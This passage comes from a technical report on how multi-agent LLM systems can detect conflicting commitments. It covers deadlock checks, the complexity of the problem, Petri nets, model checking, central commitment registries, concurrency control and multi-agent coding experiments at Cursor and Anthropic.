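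These waits form a wait-for graph, which the system checks in every frame of the game. When agent A starts waiting for agent B, the system follows the chain of waits from B. If the chain leads to A, the new wait would close a cycle, and the system prompts the LLM for a new plan. The check takes little computation because each agent usually waits for at most one other, so with five agents the system follows at most a handful of waits.

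You et al. also let an agent wait for either of two conditions, such as a teammate's arrival or an enemy's low health. A cycle that includes such a wait need not be a deadlock, because the enemy's health may drop while the teammate is stuck. A false alarm would cause one unnecessary call to the LLM, which seems acceptable in a game. It would do more harm if agents had to cancel promises to customers.

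The check covers only waits between agents. If a cook waits for somebody to fill a pot and no agent plans to fill it, the graph contains no cycle, so the check misses the problem. SyncPlan has a separate component that detects outdated plans, and a time limit ends the episode if the agents remain stuck. The experiments test SyncPlan with and without the outdated-plan component, but not with and without the deadlock check, so they do not show how much the check contributes.

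## How much computation detection needs

A program that compares commitments only in pairs misses conflicts like the one between three files and two data centres. If it also checks larger groups, the work grows much faster than the number of commitments. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 commitments in force and a program can test a million groups per second:

| Groups to test | Number of groups | Time needed |
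|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 50 million | 50 seconds |
| Triples | about 167 billion | 46 hours |
| Groups of four | about 416 trillion | 13 years |
| Groups of any size | a number with 3,011 digits | longer than the age of the universe |

Each new commitment doubles the number of possible groups of commitments. At a million groups per second, testing every possible group would take about 13 days for 40 commitments and about 36 years for 50.

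Detection could still be fast despite these counts if there is a shortcut. In simple temporal networks, conflicts can be found by computing shortest paths, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of events, or about a billion steps for 1,000 events. It is harder to determine which kinds of conflict have such a shortcut.

### Four classes of problems

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the size of the input. Researchers usually consider the worst case, which is the hardest input of each size. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes, four of which matter most here.

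| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can always find the answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³ | Are these agents waiting for each other in a cycle? |
| NP | If the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Is there a schedule that keeps all these promises? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | The question has the form "for every X, is there a suitable Y?" or "is there an X that works for every Y?" | Can this agent keep its promises whatever the others do? |
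| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can these agents ever reach a given state? |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all problems in NP quickly.

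Complexity theorists consider it very unlikely that NP and PSPACE are the same class, and this belief can help expose faulty tests. In *Decidability and complexity of Petri net problems*, Esparza describes a proposed test for whether a system can reach a given state. The test would have put a PSPACE-complete problem into NP, so he concluded that it was almost certainly wrong, although he had no counterexample. Stephan Melzer then found a small one.

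### Checks that stay fast

The marketplace procedure spreads out its work by comparing each new norm with those already added. Adding 10,000 norms takes about 50 million comparisons in total, one for each pair, but the last norm needs only 9,999. At a million comparisons per second, checking the last norm takes about a hundredth of a second. The same calculation applies to a pairwise test for commitments, as long as the program checks each commitment when an agent makes it.

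Finding a deadlock that already exists is also in P, even if some agents need everything they are waiting for and others need only one of several things. A program first marks every agent that is not waiting. It then marks each agent that the marked agents could unblock, and repeats this until it can mark no more. Any agents left unmarked are stuck. Each round before the last marks at least one more agent, so 10,000 agents need at most 10,000 rounds.

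### Keeping unconditional promises together

If all of an agent's commitments are unconditional, a program only has to check whether the agent can keep them all, since an agent that can keep the full set can also keep any part of it. This problem is in NP because a plan that keeps every commitment proves that the answer is yes.

Checking whether promises conflict is NP-complete if agents can promise any combination of conditions. The standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "b or not c or d" can all be made true at once. An agent could promise each condition to a different customer, so a fast test for conflicting promises would also solve the standard problem quickly. *Constraint satisfaction as a tool for modeling and checking feasibility* (Günay and Yolum, 2013) proposes using constraint satisfaction, which is NP-complete in general for the same reason.

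A small change in what agents can promise may move the problem into another complexity class. For example, the hosting company promises customers that it will keep certain files in different data centres. If there are two centres, a program can put one file in the northern centre, every file that must be kept apart from it in the southern centre, and so on. Each placement follows from an earlier one, so the program either places all the files or finds one that would have to be in both centres. This takes time proportional to the number of files and promises.

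If there is a third centre in the west, a file that can't share a centre with one in the north can go south or west. The program has to pick one, and the mistake may not show up until much later if the pick is wrong. This problem is the same as colouring a network with three colours so that connected points differ, which is NP-complete.

If the workshop with one bench can interrupt repairs, working each day on the available repair with the earliest deadline keeps all its promises whenever any schedule can. If it cannot interrupt repairs, deciding whether any schedule keeps them all is NP-complete.

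### Why conditions make the check harder

Conditional commitments raise a different question, because the agent does not know which of them will become active. Let x stand for everything the other agents do and y for everything the debtor does. The debtor's n commitments are consistent if:

for every x there is a y such that (ante₁(x) → con₁(y)) ∧ … ∧ (anteₙ(x) → conₙ(y)).

The arrow means "if … then", and x and y must respect the fixed limits on what agents can do. This is equivalent to testing every group of commitments, because each x activates one group and the debtor then needs a y that fulfils every commitment in that group.

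De Clercq and colleagues prove that checking whether an agent has a workable plan for every possible situation is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A single plan doesn't prove that the answer is yes, because the agent may need different plans for different situations. If 20 customers can each accept or decline an offer, there are 1,048,576 situations. Proving that the answer is no requires a situation in which no plan works, and confirming that no plan works there is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. A program therefore has to search through the situations and, for each one it considers, search for a plan.

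The standard complete problem for this level asks whether, for every x, some y satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or y₁ or y₃". An agent can express this condition as a commitment to make y₁ or y₃ true if x₁ is false and x₂ is true. A fast general test for conflicts among such commitments is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would solve every problem at this level quickly.

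The extra search is unnecessary when customers decide independently, which is common. All of them may then accept, and no other outcome requires more of the agent, so the program only has to check whether the agent could keep every promise at once. This puts the problem back in NP. The full check matters when some antecedents exclude others, as with bids for one painting.

A related problem is finding a deal that a group can carry out without outside help. The group needs a choice that works whatever the others do, and De Clercq and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is also complete for the second level. In the disarmament example, nations 1 and 2 might agree to disarm together, but they cannot settle the deal by themselves because nation 1 has promised nation 3 to stay armed if nation 3 does.

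### Predicting whether a conflict can ever arise

All the checks so far use a fixed list of commitments or norms. A designer may want to know more, namely whether the agents could ever create a conflict. Gaertner and colleagues divide this into three questions about their marketplace:

- **Is there a conflict now?** If not, they call the current state, or snapshot, conflict-free. A program compares the obligations in each activity with the prohibitions there, which takes polynomial time.
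- **Will the norms now in force lead to a conflict as the rules pass them on?** A program applies the rules and checks the state after each step. If it finds no conflict, the sequence is conflict-free.
- **Can the agents bring about a conflict by anything they do?** If not, the system is conflict-resistant.

Gaertner and colleagues also consider checking a sequence to take polynomial time, because the current state determines what follows, but this holds only if the sequence is short. Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg (1995), in *Complexity Results for 1-safe Nets*, prove that predicting whether a system will reach a given state can be PSPACE-complete even if only one step is possible at any time. Such a system has a single future, but it may need exponentially many steps to reach that state. This could matter if rules can trigger each other in long loops, but it is unlikely to matter where a payment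 triggers only a single duty to deliver.

Gaertner and colleagues study conflict-resistance by translating the marketplace into a Petri net, a standard model of processes that run in parallel. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. Here, each activity's list of norms is a place, each norm in force is a token, and each rule that links activities is a transition. They then ask whether the net can reach a state that contains a conflict. They call this reachability problem NP-complete for ordinary Petri nets, citing a 1989 survey.

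That classification is wrong for Petri nets in general. The table combines the results that Cheng and colleagues collected with a later result for nets without limits. "Stuck" means that no transition in the net can occur.

| Kind of net | Can it reach a given state? | Can it get stuck? |
|---|---|---|
| No loops in the net | NP-complete | linear time |
| At most one token in each place | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
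| Any number of tokens | Ackermann-complete | at least as hard |

The middle row fits a marketplace with a fixed list of possible norms, each of which is either in force or not. With 300 possible norms, there are 2³⁰⁰ states. Cheng and colleagues describe a procedure that guesses a path one step at a time and stores only the current state and a step counter, which together take 600 bits. But the path may have close to 2³⁰⁰ steps, and a real computer has to try the alternatives instead of guessing, so the obstacle is running time rather than memory. Esparza notes that the problem stays in PSPACE even if places can hold more than one token, provided the designer knows the limit in advance.

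The same table shows how much harder it is to predict a deadlock than to find one. A program can easily check whether a Petri net is deadlocked now, but deciding whether it could ever deadlock is PSPACE-complete when each place holds at most one token.

### When there is no limit

Without a limit on tokens, the problem is far harder. Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that reachability needs at least exponential memory in the worst case, so the NP-complete label was already wrong in 2007. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) settled the exact complexity using an equivalent model made of counters. Jérôme Leroux independently proved the same lower bound in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021).

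The name of the class refers to a sequence of functions, each made by repeating the one before. The first function doubles n. Repeated doubling gives the second, 2ⁿ, and repeating that gives the third, a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The tower equals 65,536 for n = 4 and has 19,729 digits for n = 5. The Ackermann function switches to the next function in the sequence each time n grows by one. No method can avoid this kind of growth in computation on every input.

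Reachability is easier to decide with few counters. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (Chen, Fu and Zheng, 2026) shows that polynomial memory is enough for four counters. *Reachability in 3-VAS* (2026) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for three and four, and *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) extends this to five. A marketplace would need many more counters, one for each kind of norm in each activity.

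However, a conflict check requires less than reachability, which fixes the number of tokens in every place. A conflict exists whenever an activity contains a matching obligation and prohibition, whatever else it contains. The check therefore only needs to determine whether the net can reach a state with at least these two tokens, a problem called coverability. For ordinary Petri nets, coverability is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. This is much better than Ackermann growth but still well above NP.

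The marketplace's tokens also carry data, such as names, quantities and times. If there are finitely many possible values, a program can convert the net into an ordinary one, but *Methods for Efficient Unfolding of Colored Petri Nets* notes that the ordinary net's size can grow exponentially. If tokens can carry newly created names, such as a fresh order number for every sale, reachability becomes undecidable, so no program can answer it for every net. *Decidability and complexity of Petri nets with unordered data* shows that coverability remains decidable for such nets, but the computation it needs can grow as fast as the Ackermann function in the worst case.

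### Proofs for any number of agents

An open marketplace would need a proof that still holds when more agents join. Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, surveys this problem for identical agents that have no names and run the same simple program. The question is whether any of them can reach an unsafe state, however many there are. The answer depends mainly on how they communicate:

| Communication | Complexity |
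|---|---|
| Each message reaches every agent | at least Ackermann |
| A shared record that an agent can lock while using it | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Messages between two agents, with one agent in a special role | EXPSPACE-complete |
| A shared record without locks, with some agents in special roles | NP-complete |
| Messages between two agents, or a shared record without locks, and all agents start alike | P |

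Better coordination makes the agents harder to predict. With locks, identical agents can choose a leader, because only one of them gets the lock first. They can also count by controlling how many of them are in a given state.

The problem in the last row is easy because there can always be more agents. A program lists the states that agents start in, then in each round adds every state that an exchange between agents in listed states can produce. When one agent moves to a new state, other agents can still be in its old state, so the program never has to remove a state from the list. The list is complete after at most as many rounds as there are states.

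Commitments name their debtors and creditors, so these results do not apply to them directly. If each agent can address particular neighbours, the problem becomes undecidable. Esparza explains this with a row of agents that each act as one cell of a computer's memory. A long enough row can run any program, so predicting whether an agent will reach an unsafe state requires predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

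### Checking every state of a commitment protocol

For a fixed number of agents, designers can use a model checker, a program that takes a description of the agents and a property and determines whether the property holds in every possible run. If the property does not hold, the program can show a run in which it fails.

Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012), in *Communicative Commitments*, extended a model checker to handle commitments and their fulfilment. They tested it on an Irish insurer's process for car damage claims, with six agents: the insurer, a policyholder, a call centre, a repairer, an assessor and an inspector. One property they checked was that a valid claim never exists without the repairer being committed to repair the car. The model passed all the tests. When they considered a policyholder who fails to pay the insurer, the checker produced a run in which the promised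 payment could no longer happen.

They then increased the number of agents:

| Agents | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41 | 1 second | 11 MB |
| 12 | 1,669 | 11 seconds | 22 MB |
| 24 | 2.7 million | 49 seconds | 47 MB |
| 36 | 4.3 billion | 7.6 minutes | 44 MB |
| 48 | 6.9 trillion | 4 hours | 132 MB |

Every six additional agents multiplied the number of states by about 40. This state explosion is the main limit of model checking. The program handled trillions of states by storing large sets of them as compact diagrams instead of listing them. Even so, going from 36 to 48 agents made the check 32 times slower.

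Bentahar and colleagues prove two results about the complexity of checking a property. The problem is in P if the input lists every state, and the time then grows in proportion to the length of the list times the length of the property. It is PSPACE-complete if the input describes each agent separately. The results are consistent because the list of states can be exponentially longer than the descriptions of the agents. The PSPACE result is the one that matters to designers, because they write the descriptions.

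The number of states grows by almost the same factor with every six agents added, as one would expect if the larger models contained several copies of the claims process that hardly affect each other. If the eight copies were fully independent, a designer could avoid the explosion by checking one copy with 41 states instead of a combined model with trillions.

The method needs a description of what each agent might do, and nobody has one for an LLM agent. A designer can instead assume that the agent may send any message the protocol allows, at any time. A proof then covers whatever the language model writes, provided other software blocks messages the protocol doesn't allow. This assumption causes false alarms about conflicts that a sensible agent would avoid. Bentahar and colleagues' logic also leaves out conditional commitments, delegation and assignment, which cause many conflicts between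 commitments.

### Does hard in theory mean impossible in practice?

A worst-case result guarantees that some inputs are hard, but it is little guide to the inputs that arise in business. Gaertner and colleagues conclude from NP-completeness that nobody can check a marketplace in advance within a reasonable time, but this would not follow even if the problem were NP-complete. Esparza argued in the 1990s that NP-complete problems were no longer intractable, because commercial programs routinely solved large instances. He added that model checkers were already succeeding on many real systems, although the problems they solve are PSPACE-complete.

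Coverability is an example of a harder problem. *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (Geffroy, Leroux and Sutre, 2016) describes a tool that starts from the bad states and works backwards to the states that could lead to them. It avoids much of the search by discarding any state that breaks a simple rule which all reachable states obey. The tool solved 143 problems in 5,517 seconds, or about 39 seconds each, while an older tool needed 10,318 seconds. The comparison includes only problems the older tool could solve, so the average leaves out harder ones.

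Solvers can also help with conditional commitments. One solver searches for a situation in which the commitments might conflict, and another searches for a plan that keeps them all in that situation. If there is a plan, the program rules out every other situation it covers and continues searching. In the example with 20 customers, a plan that serves everyone who might accept would cover all 1,048,576 situations.

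An agent that makes promises one at a time can also keep its current plan and check whether each new request fits into it, which is quick. It needs a solver only if the request doesn't fit. If the solver finds no new plan within a second, the agent can decline. In a hard case, the agent then loses some business but doesn't break a promise. This does not work for obligations that the agent cannot refuse, such as those a marketplace imposes.

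Dividing commitments by the resources they share may reduce computation most. Suppose the 10,000 commitments fall into 1,000 sets of ten, and no two sets share a resource. Within these sets there are 45,000 pairs, compared with 50 million among all the commitments, and about a million groups of any size. A program that tests a million groups per second could check them all in about a second.

This works only while the sets stay separate. If two sets of ten depend on the same courier, the program has to treat them as one set of 20, which contains more than a million groups. A courier that serves every shop in the marketplace could connect all 10,000 commitments. The program could still add up the courier's deliveries for each day, but it could no longer test every group.

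Checking for conflicts is usually easy when agents have plenty of spare capacity or are heavily overbooked, and tends to be hardest when they are close to the limit. An agent that tries to use all its capacity will therefore meet hard cases more often. In an open marketplace, somebody could also write complicated conditions to slow down the check. Limiting what agents can promise, for example to dates and amounts, prevents much of this.

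Proofs about all future behaviour also may no longer apply once the system changes. If a proof takes four hours and a marketplace changes its rules every hour, each proof is out of date before it is finished. New commitments do not cause this problem if the protocol already allows for them, but a new type of agent or a new rule does. It is therefore more realistic to prove properties of a small, stable protocol in advance and to check commitments as agents make them.

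## Keeping all commitments in a central registry

A commitment registry keeps a list of the commitments in force. When an agent makes a new commitment, the registry compares it with those on the list. In the simplest design, one service holds the whole list.

### What an entry contains

A registry that records only the four parts of C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) cannot find every conflict. The workshop's three repairs could not all be done because they needed the same bench at certain times, so the registry also has to record resources and times.

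Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, design a shared record for agents of different companies and work through a booking. An airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption, and one hotel agrees to supply 120 of them for one night at 600 dirhams each. A registry entry for the hotel's promise could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor and creditor | hotel, airline |
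| Antecedent | true (the airline settles the bill later, on account) |
| Consequent | the airline's passengers have 120 rooms |
| Resources | 120 rooms from the hotel's stock |
| Time window | one night |
| State | active |
| Evidence | the exact offer, the airline's acceptance, the hotel's confirmation, and proof that both agents had authority to agree |

The airline's promise to pay up to 72,000 dirhams would have its own entry. The evidence has to identify the exact version of the offer because the hotel first asked for 640 dirhams per room. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, every revised offer is a new record, so an approval of the first offer doesn't apply to the final one.

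### Submit, check, record or refuse

An agent submits a commitment to the registry before sending it to the other party. The registry checks whether the agent has the authority to make it, then looks for existing entries that conflict with it or need the same resource. If the commitment passes, the registry records it and the agent can send it. Otherwise, the registry rejects it.

For a budget, the check is an addition. The airline may accept an offer if

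money already committed + money reserved for unanswered acceptances + the most this offer could cost ≤ budget.

The airline has 200,000 dirhams. The first hotel costs 72,000 and the second costs 58,000 for 100 rooms, which leaves 70,000. A third hotel offers the last 80 rooms for 52,000, so the airline can accept. Each hotel makes the same kind of check on its rooms.

A refusal can just tell the agent to try again, or it can also explain the conflict. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that share data, points out that an explanation lets an agent change its plan, for example by avoiding the contested resource. This helps only if the model can use the explanation.

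### When two agents check at the same time

Suppose the airline has booked the first two hotels, and two of its agents now work in parallel. One tries to book the third hotel for 52,000 dirhams, and the other tries to hire buses for 30,000.

| Step | Hotel agent | Bus agent | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks: 70,000 left, so 52,000 fits | | 130,000 |
| 2 | | checks: 70,000 left, so 30,000 fits | 130,000 |
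| 3 | records 52,000 | | 182,000 |
| 4 | | records 30,000 | 212,000 |

Both checks were correct when the agents made them, but the airline has now promised 12,000 dirhams more than it has. *S-Bus* (2026) defines this kind of race exactly. Two agents read the same version of some shared data, each prepares a change, and both save their changes as if that version were still current. Neither reads the data again after the first change.

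The registry can prevent the race by making the check and the record a single indivisible step, which databases call a transaction. If the hotel agent's transaction comes first, the bus agent's check fails because the total is already 182,000 and only 18,000 is left. If the bus agent's comes first, the registry rejects the hotel booking instead. Either way the airline stays within its budget, but the order of the transactions determines which booking is accepted, regardless of which is more important.

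Simple tools are enough when agents only need to claim whole tasks. Course slides from UT Austin suggest having each agent try to create a directory named after the task it wants. The operating system lets only one agent create it, and the others learn that it already exists.

Eberhardt and Habiba explored a small model of their design with two deals. No state broke the rules in any of the three configurations, which had 448, 448 and 576 reachable states. When they removed the check on the budget or on the rooms, the model reached states in which a company had promised too much. The companies' side of the design exists only as a specification, so the exploration tests the rules rather than a working system.

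The guarantee also holds only if every program that uses the resource goes through the same check. If the hotel's staff can assign rooms in a separate booking system, the registry may approve a promise of rooms that are already taken.

### Locks or optimistic control

The indivisible step takes milliseconds, but an LLM agent may read the registry, think for several minutes and then submit a commitment. Designers have two standard ways to handle changes to the registry during that time. With locks, an agent reserves the data it is using, and other agents wait until it finishes. With optimistic concurrency control, agents don't wait. When an agent submits its work, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed, and if so the agent has to start again.

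Locks and optimistic control are both wasteful when agents think for minutes, because locks keep other agents idle and optimistic control throws away finished work. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither is always better. The choice depends on how often agents conflict and on how wasteful it is to wait or repeat work.

*CoAgent* compares the two methods on ten pairs of tasks chosen to make the agents interfere with each other. Two LLM agents attempted each pair ten times with each method.

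| Method | Speed compared with one agent after the other | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the text to process |
| Notifying agents of changes | 1.4 times | correct about 5% less often than one after the other |

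In one pair, the first agent repaired a faulty software image that three services were using, while the second set up a new service by copying the image from one of them. With locks, the agents deadlocked because each had read something the other needed to change, and the second agent had to start over. With optimistic control, the second agent lost about 32 seconds because it had begun by looking at every service, so the first agent's repairs invalidated its work. The last method in the table notified the second agent that the image had changed, and the agent corrected one setting. The drawback is that the model has to judge whether a change matters, which it got wrong in five of 100 trials.

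A commitment registry can avoid much of this overhead by checking whether a commitment still fits, rather than whether anything has changed. Suppose the bus agent reads that 70,000 dirhams are left and decides to spend 30,000 on buses, but another agent spends 10,000 while the bus agent's model is still running. Standard optimistic control would reject the bus commitment because the balance has changed. A registry that checks the commitment against the new balance would accept it, since 60,000 dirhams are still available. The registry needs to lock the budget only for the milliseconds the check takes, when no model is running.

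An agent that wants to be sure of the money while it negotiates can place a hold, and the registry then counts that money as reserved. A hold of 52,000 dirhams affects other agents only if they need more than what remains.

### When an agent crashes or forgets

If an agent crashes after placing a hold, the money stays reserved forever unless the hold expires. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol with this kind of expiry for agents that belong to different owners. Each agent tells a central coordinator what it intends to do, which resources it will use and how long the announcement is valid. The coordinator reports any overlaps before the agents start. Agents also send regular signals that they are still running. If an agent's signals stop, the coordinator suspends that agent's announcements, and another agent can apply to take over the work.

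A crashed agent may come back and continue a task that now belongs to another agent. The coordinator guards against changes based on old information by comparing a fingerprint of the data the agent started from with the current data, and it rejects the change if they differ. In a demonstration, two agents wanted to edit the same files and agreed that an urgent security fix should go first. The second agent then submitted a change based on the old files, and the coordinator made it redo the work on the new ones.

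The announcements are not quite commitments, because they have no creditor and an agent can withdraw one whenever it likes. Qian and colleagues' evidence for the protocol's speed is weak. Three agents reviewed connected pieces of code in 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds without it. But this was a single run, and without the protocol the agents had to work one after another, so much of the gain probably came from working in parallel.

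Expiry works for holds and claims on tasks, but it is risky once another party may be relying on an agreement. Suppose the airline accepts a hotel's offer and hears nothing by the deadline. The hotel may have confirmed in time, but its message was delayed. If the airline releases the 72,000 dirhams and spends them elsewhere, it may still owe the hotel the same amount. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore keep the money reserved until the airline has the hotel's signed confirmation or refusal. This is safe, but the money stays blocked for as long as the connection is down.

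An active commitment shouldn't expire just because its debtor has crashed. If a seller agent crashes after a customer has paid, it still owes the customer the parcel, so the registry should keep the entry and alert the agent's owner.

### Cursor's experiments

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a simple registry with many agents that were writing a web browser from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin explains that all agents were equal at first and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

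Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents produced only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account, gives the equivalent output as that of one to three agents and adds that more detailed instructions did not help.

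Cursor then tried optimistic control, in which an agent's update failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents remained confused about coordination. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the project as a whole.

Part of the trouble seems to come from the lock's design rather than the central list. The agents had to operate the lock themselves, and one lock covered every task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a different arrangement at the AI company Anthropic, where sixteen agents claimed tasks by adding one small text file per task to a shared code store. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that manages the store, forced the second to pick another. Each claim therefore blocked only one task, and Git determined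 which claim came first.

Claiming tasks worked while the agents had many separate ones. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. A list of claimed tasks can't prevent this unless it also records what each task will change.

Cursor later replaced equal roles with planners and workers. A planner divides the project into parts and can create further planners for each part. Each worker carries out a single task on its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that assigned the task. Workers don't talk to each other and no longer have to compete for tasks.

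An intermediate version also had an integrator, an agent that checked and combined everyone's work. Hundreds of workers depended on this one agent, so it became a bottleneck and Cursor removed it. The system then peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour (saved changes to the code, not commitments between agents).

Cursor also chose to tolerate some conflicts. When it required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole system because many agents tried to fix it at once. It was faster to allow a small, steady number of errors and fix them in a final pass before release. This works for code because agents can repair it later, but a hotel that promises the same room to two guests may have no way to fix the mistake once both arrive.

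These are Cursor's accounts of its own system. The company changed the models, instructions and roles between designs and did not test the designs under equal conditions, so the accounts don't show how much each change helped.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) reports a later, more informative test. Cursor's old and new systems each rebuilt the database program SQLite from its manual, with the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (incompatible changes to the same code) before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. But Cursor had changed many things at once, including how agents share design decisions and who resolves conflicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

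In the new system, every change passes through one central program that Cursor built to replace Git, which handles up to about 1,000 commits a second. The integrator had been a bottleneck at a tiny fraction of that rate. A central check can evidently be fast if an ordinary program does it and no language model has to evaluate each change.

### What today's agent registries record

Several organisations run or propose agent registries, which are directories of agents, their addresses and their abilities. None of the registries described below lists what an agent has promised and to whom.

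| Registry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) agent card | an agent's name, provider, address, skills, supported features and security requirements |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry | publicly available servers that offer tools to agents |
| Agent Name Service | names, certificates that prove identity, and abilities |
| NANDA AgentFacts | facts about an agent, backed by credentials that others can verify |
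| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | skills, fields of work, addresses and authors |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | a company's own agents and the rules on what they may access |
| ERC-8004 registries | identity, clients' feedback and independent checks of past work |

The agent card is a file that an agent's host publishes to tell other agents how to use the agent. Google Cloud's list of the card's fields includes none for commitments. The closest is "capabilities", which a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation calls "a promise, not a wish list". This promise covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send notifications, so the field would not show that the agent has already rented out its only car.

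The other designs serve similar purposes. The Model Context Protocol group describes its registry as an open catalogue that helps people find, evaluate and install servers. IETF's *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a draft standard, adds a procedure for registering agents and renewing their entries. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs, including NANDA's and Microsoft's, as ways to publish and find information about agents and servers. *OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes registering each agent's identity, abilities, address and version.

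*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares how 15 mechanisms find, name and describe agents, establish trust and start interactions. The comparison does not cover commitments. In two of the directories, entries expire unless the agent renews them, a feature that a commitment registry could also use.

Two other designs come closer to recording commitments. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that one of its registries collects clients' feedback, which may help a creditor judge whether an agent is reliable. But feedback concerns past work and doesn't show what the agent currently owes. Another registry, for independent checks, was not yet in use on the main networks studied.

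*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that links each agent to the person or company legally responsible for it and to the legal documents that define its authority. Software would check each action against these documents before the agent takes it. The register would make it easier to find out what binds an agent, but detecting conflicts early would also require comparing the documents with one another.

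A commitment registry could still build on these directories. It has to verify that an entry comes from the hotel it names, and certificates and signed cards can help with that.

### Should one registry hold everything?

A central registry can find conflicts that no single agent can see. For example, it could have immediately found the cycle of waiting between the writer, the lawyer and the analyst. It would also put all commitments in a single order, so agents could not dispute which promise came first. Designers would need to record facts only once, such as the cleaning day for rented tents.

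Whether a single registry becomes a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did, depends on how it checks for conflicts. At a million comparisons per second, a registry with 10,000 entries could check about 100 new commitments a second. It could handle far more by comparing only commitments that share a resource. Hard scheduling problems are a greater threat, because a single one could delay every agent. To prevent this, the agent making the commitment can solve the problem first and submit its schedule with the commitment. The registry then only has to verify the schedule, which is quick.

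A central service can also fail. When the coordinator in Qian and colleagues' protocol is down, agents may read and plan but must not change shared data. When it recovers, the coordinator restores its records from a saved copy and a log, and it rejects messages from before the failure. A failed commitment registry would similarly stop agents from making new commitments, though they could still fulfil existing ones. A standby copy would shorten the interruption, and a short interruption seems acceptable for most businesses.

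Confidentiality is a harder problem. The three hotels compete with each other, and a hotel that learns late in the evening that the airline is still 80 rooms short has a reason to raise its price. Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that only the airline can see all three deals, and that each hotel may see only its own, which it could also find in its message log.

A trusted operator could hold all the commitments and show each agent only its own, but refusals can still reveal information. If an agent can submit trial commitments against the airline's budget, and the registry accepts one for 70,000 dirhams but refuses one for 70,001, the agent learns that exactly 70,000 dirhams are left. The operator can reduce this risk by letting only the airline's own agents draw on its budget.

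Many conflicts can be detected without a registry that covers everyone. Charlie's two rentals, the physician's two appointments and the airline's budget each involve one debtor with too many promises. The debtor's company can find these conflicts with an internal registry, without telling anyone else. That registry would miss a cycle of promises among three companies unless their registries exchanged some information.

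The last problem is agents that never register, or that make some promises elsewhere. Qian and colleagues' coordinator rejects messages from unregistered senders, but it can't stop two agents from making a deal by email. The registry has more influence if it controls the resource. If a hotel gives out keys only for recorded bookings, an agent can still make an unrecorded promise and break it, but that promise can't take a room from a guest whose booking is recorded. Customers then have a good reason to insist on a recorded booking.

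This doesn't work for promises that need no such resource, like the lawyer's promise to clear some data. An LLM agent can make one in a single sentence without registering it, just as some of Cursor's agents changed the shared file without taking the lock. It would be safer if the software that sends the agent's messages checked each one for promises and registered them before sending it, but the software would have to recognise promises in ordinary language.

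## Finding conflicts without a central registry

Competing companies may never agree to put their promises on one list, in which case their agents have to find conflicts using their own records and whatever they are willing to tell each other. A single list also has a technical drawback. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a system with one store of norms stops working whenever agents cannot reach it, while one that divides its records among several places loses its functions gradually.

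### What an agent can find alone

An agent has a record of every promise it has made, so it can check those promises against each other without asking anyone. This is enough to catch conflicts like Charlie's two rentals. In the architecture that Chopra and colleagues describe, a filter sits between the network and the part of the agent that makes decisions. The filter records every message the agent sends or receives and discards any outgoing message that the protocol does not allow. A conflict check could run in the same place. This would suit LLM agents, because the filter is an ordinary program and the model cannot send anything except through it.

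An agent working alone will miss conflicts over resources it shares with others. Suppose a courier can make ten deliveries tomorrow, and two shops each promise six customers next-day delivery by this courier. Each shop's promises look feasible on their own, but together they need twelve deliveries. The courier can find the problem if both shops book deliveries before promising them, since the first six bookings leave room for only four more. So if one agent controls a resource and the others ask it before committing to use it, that agent can detect conflicts over the resource by checking only its own bookings.

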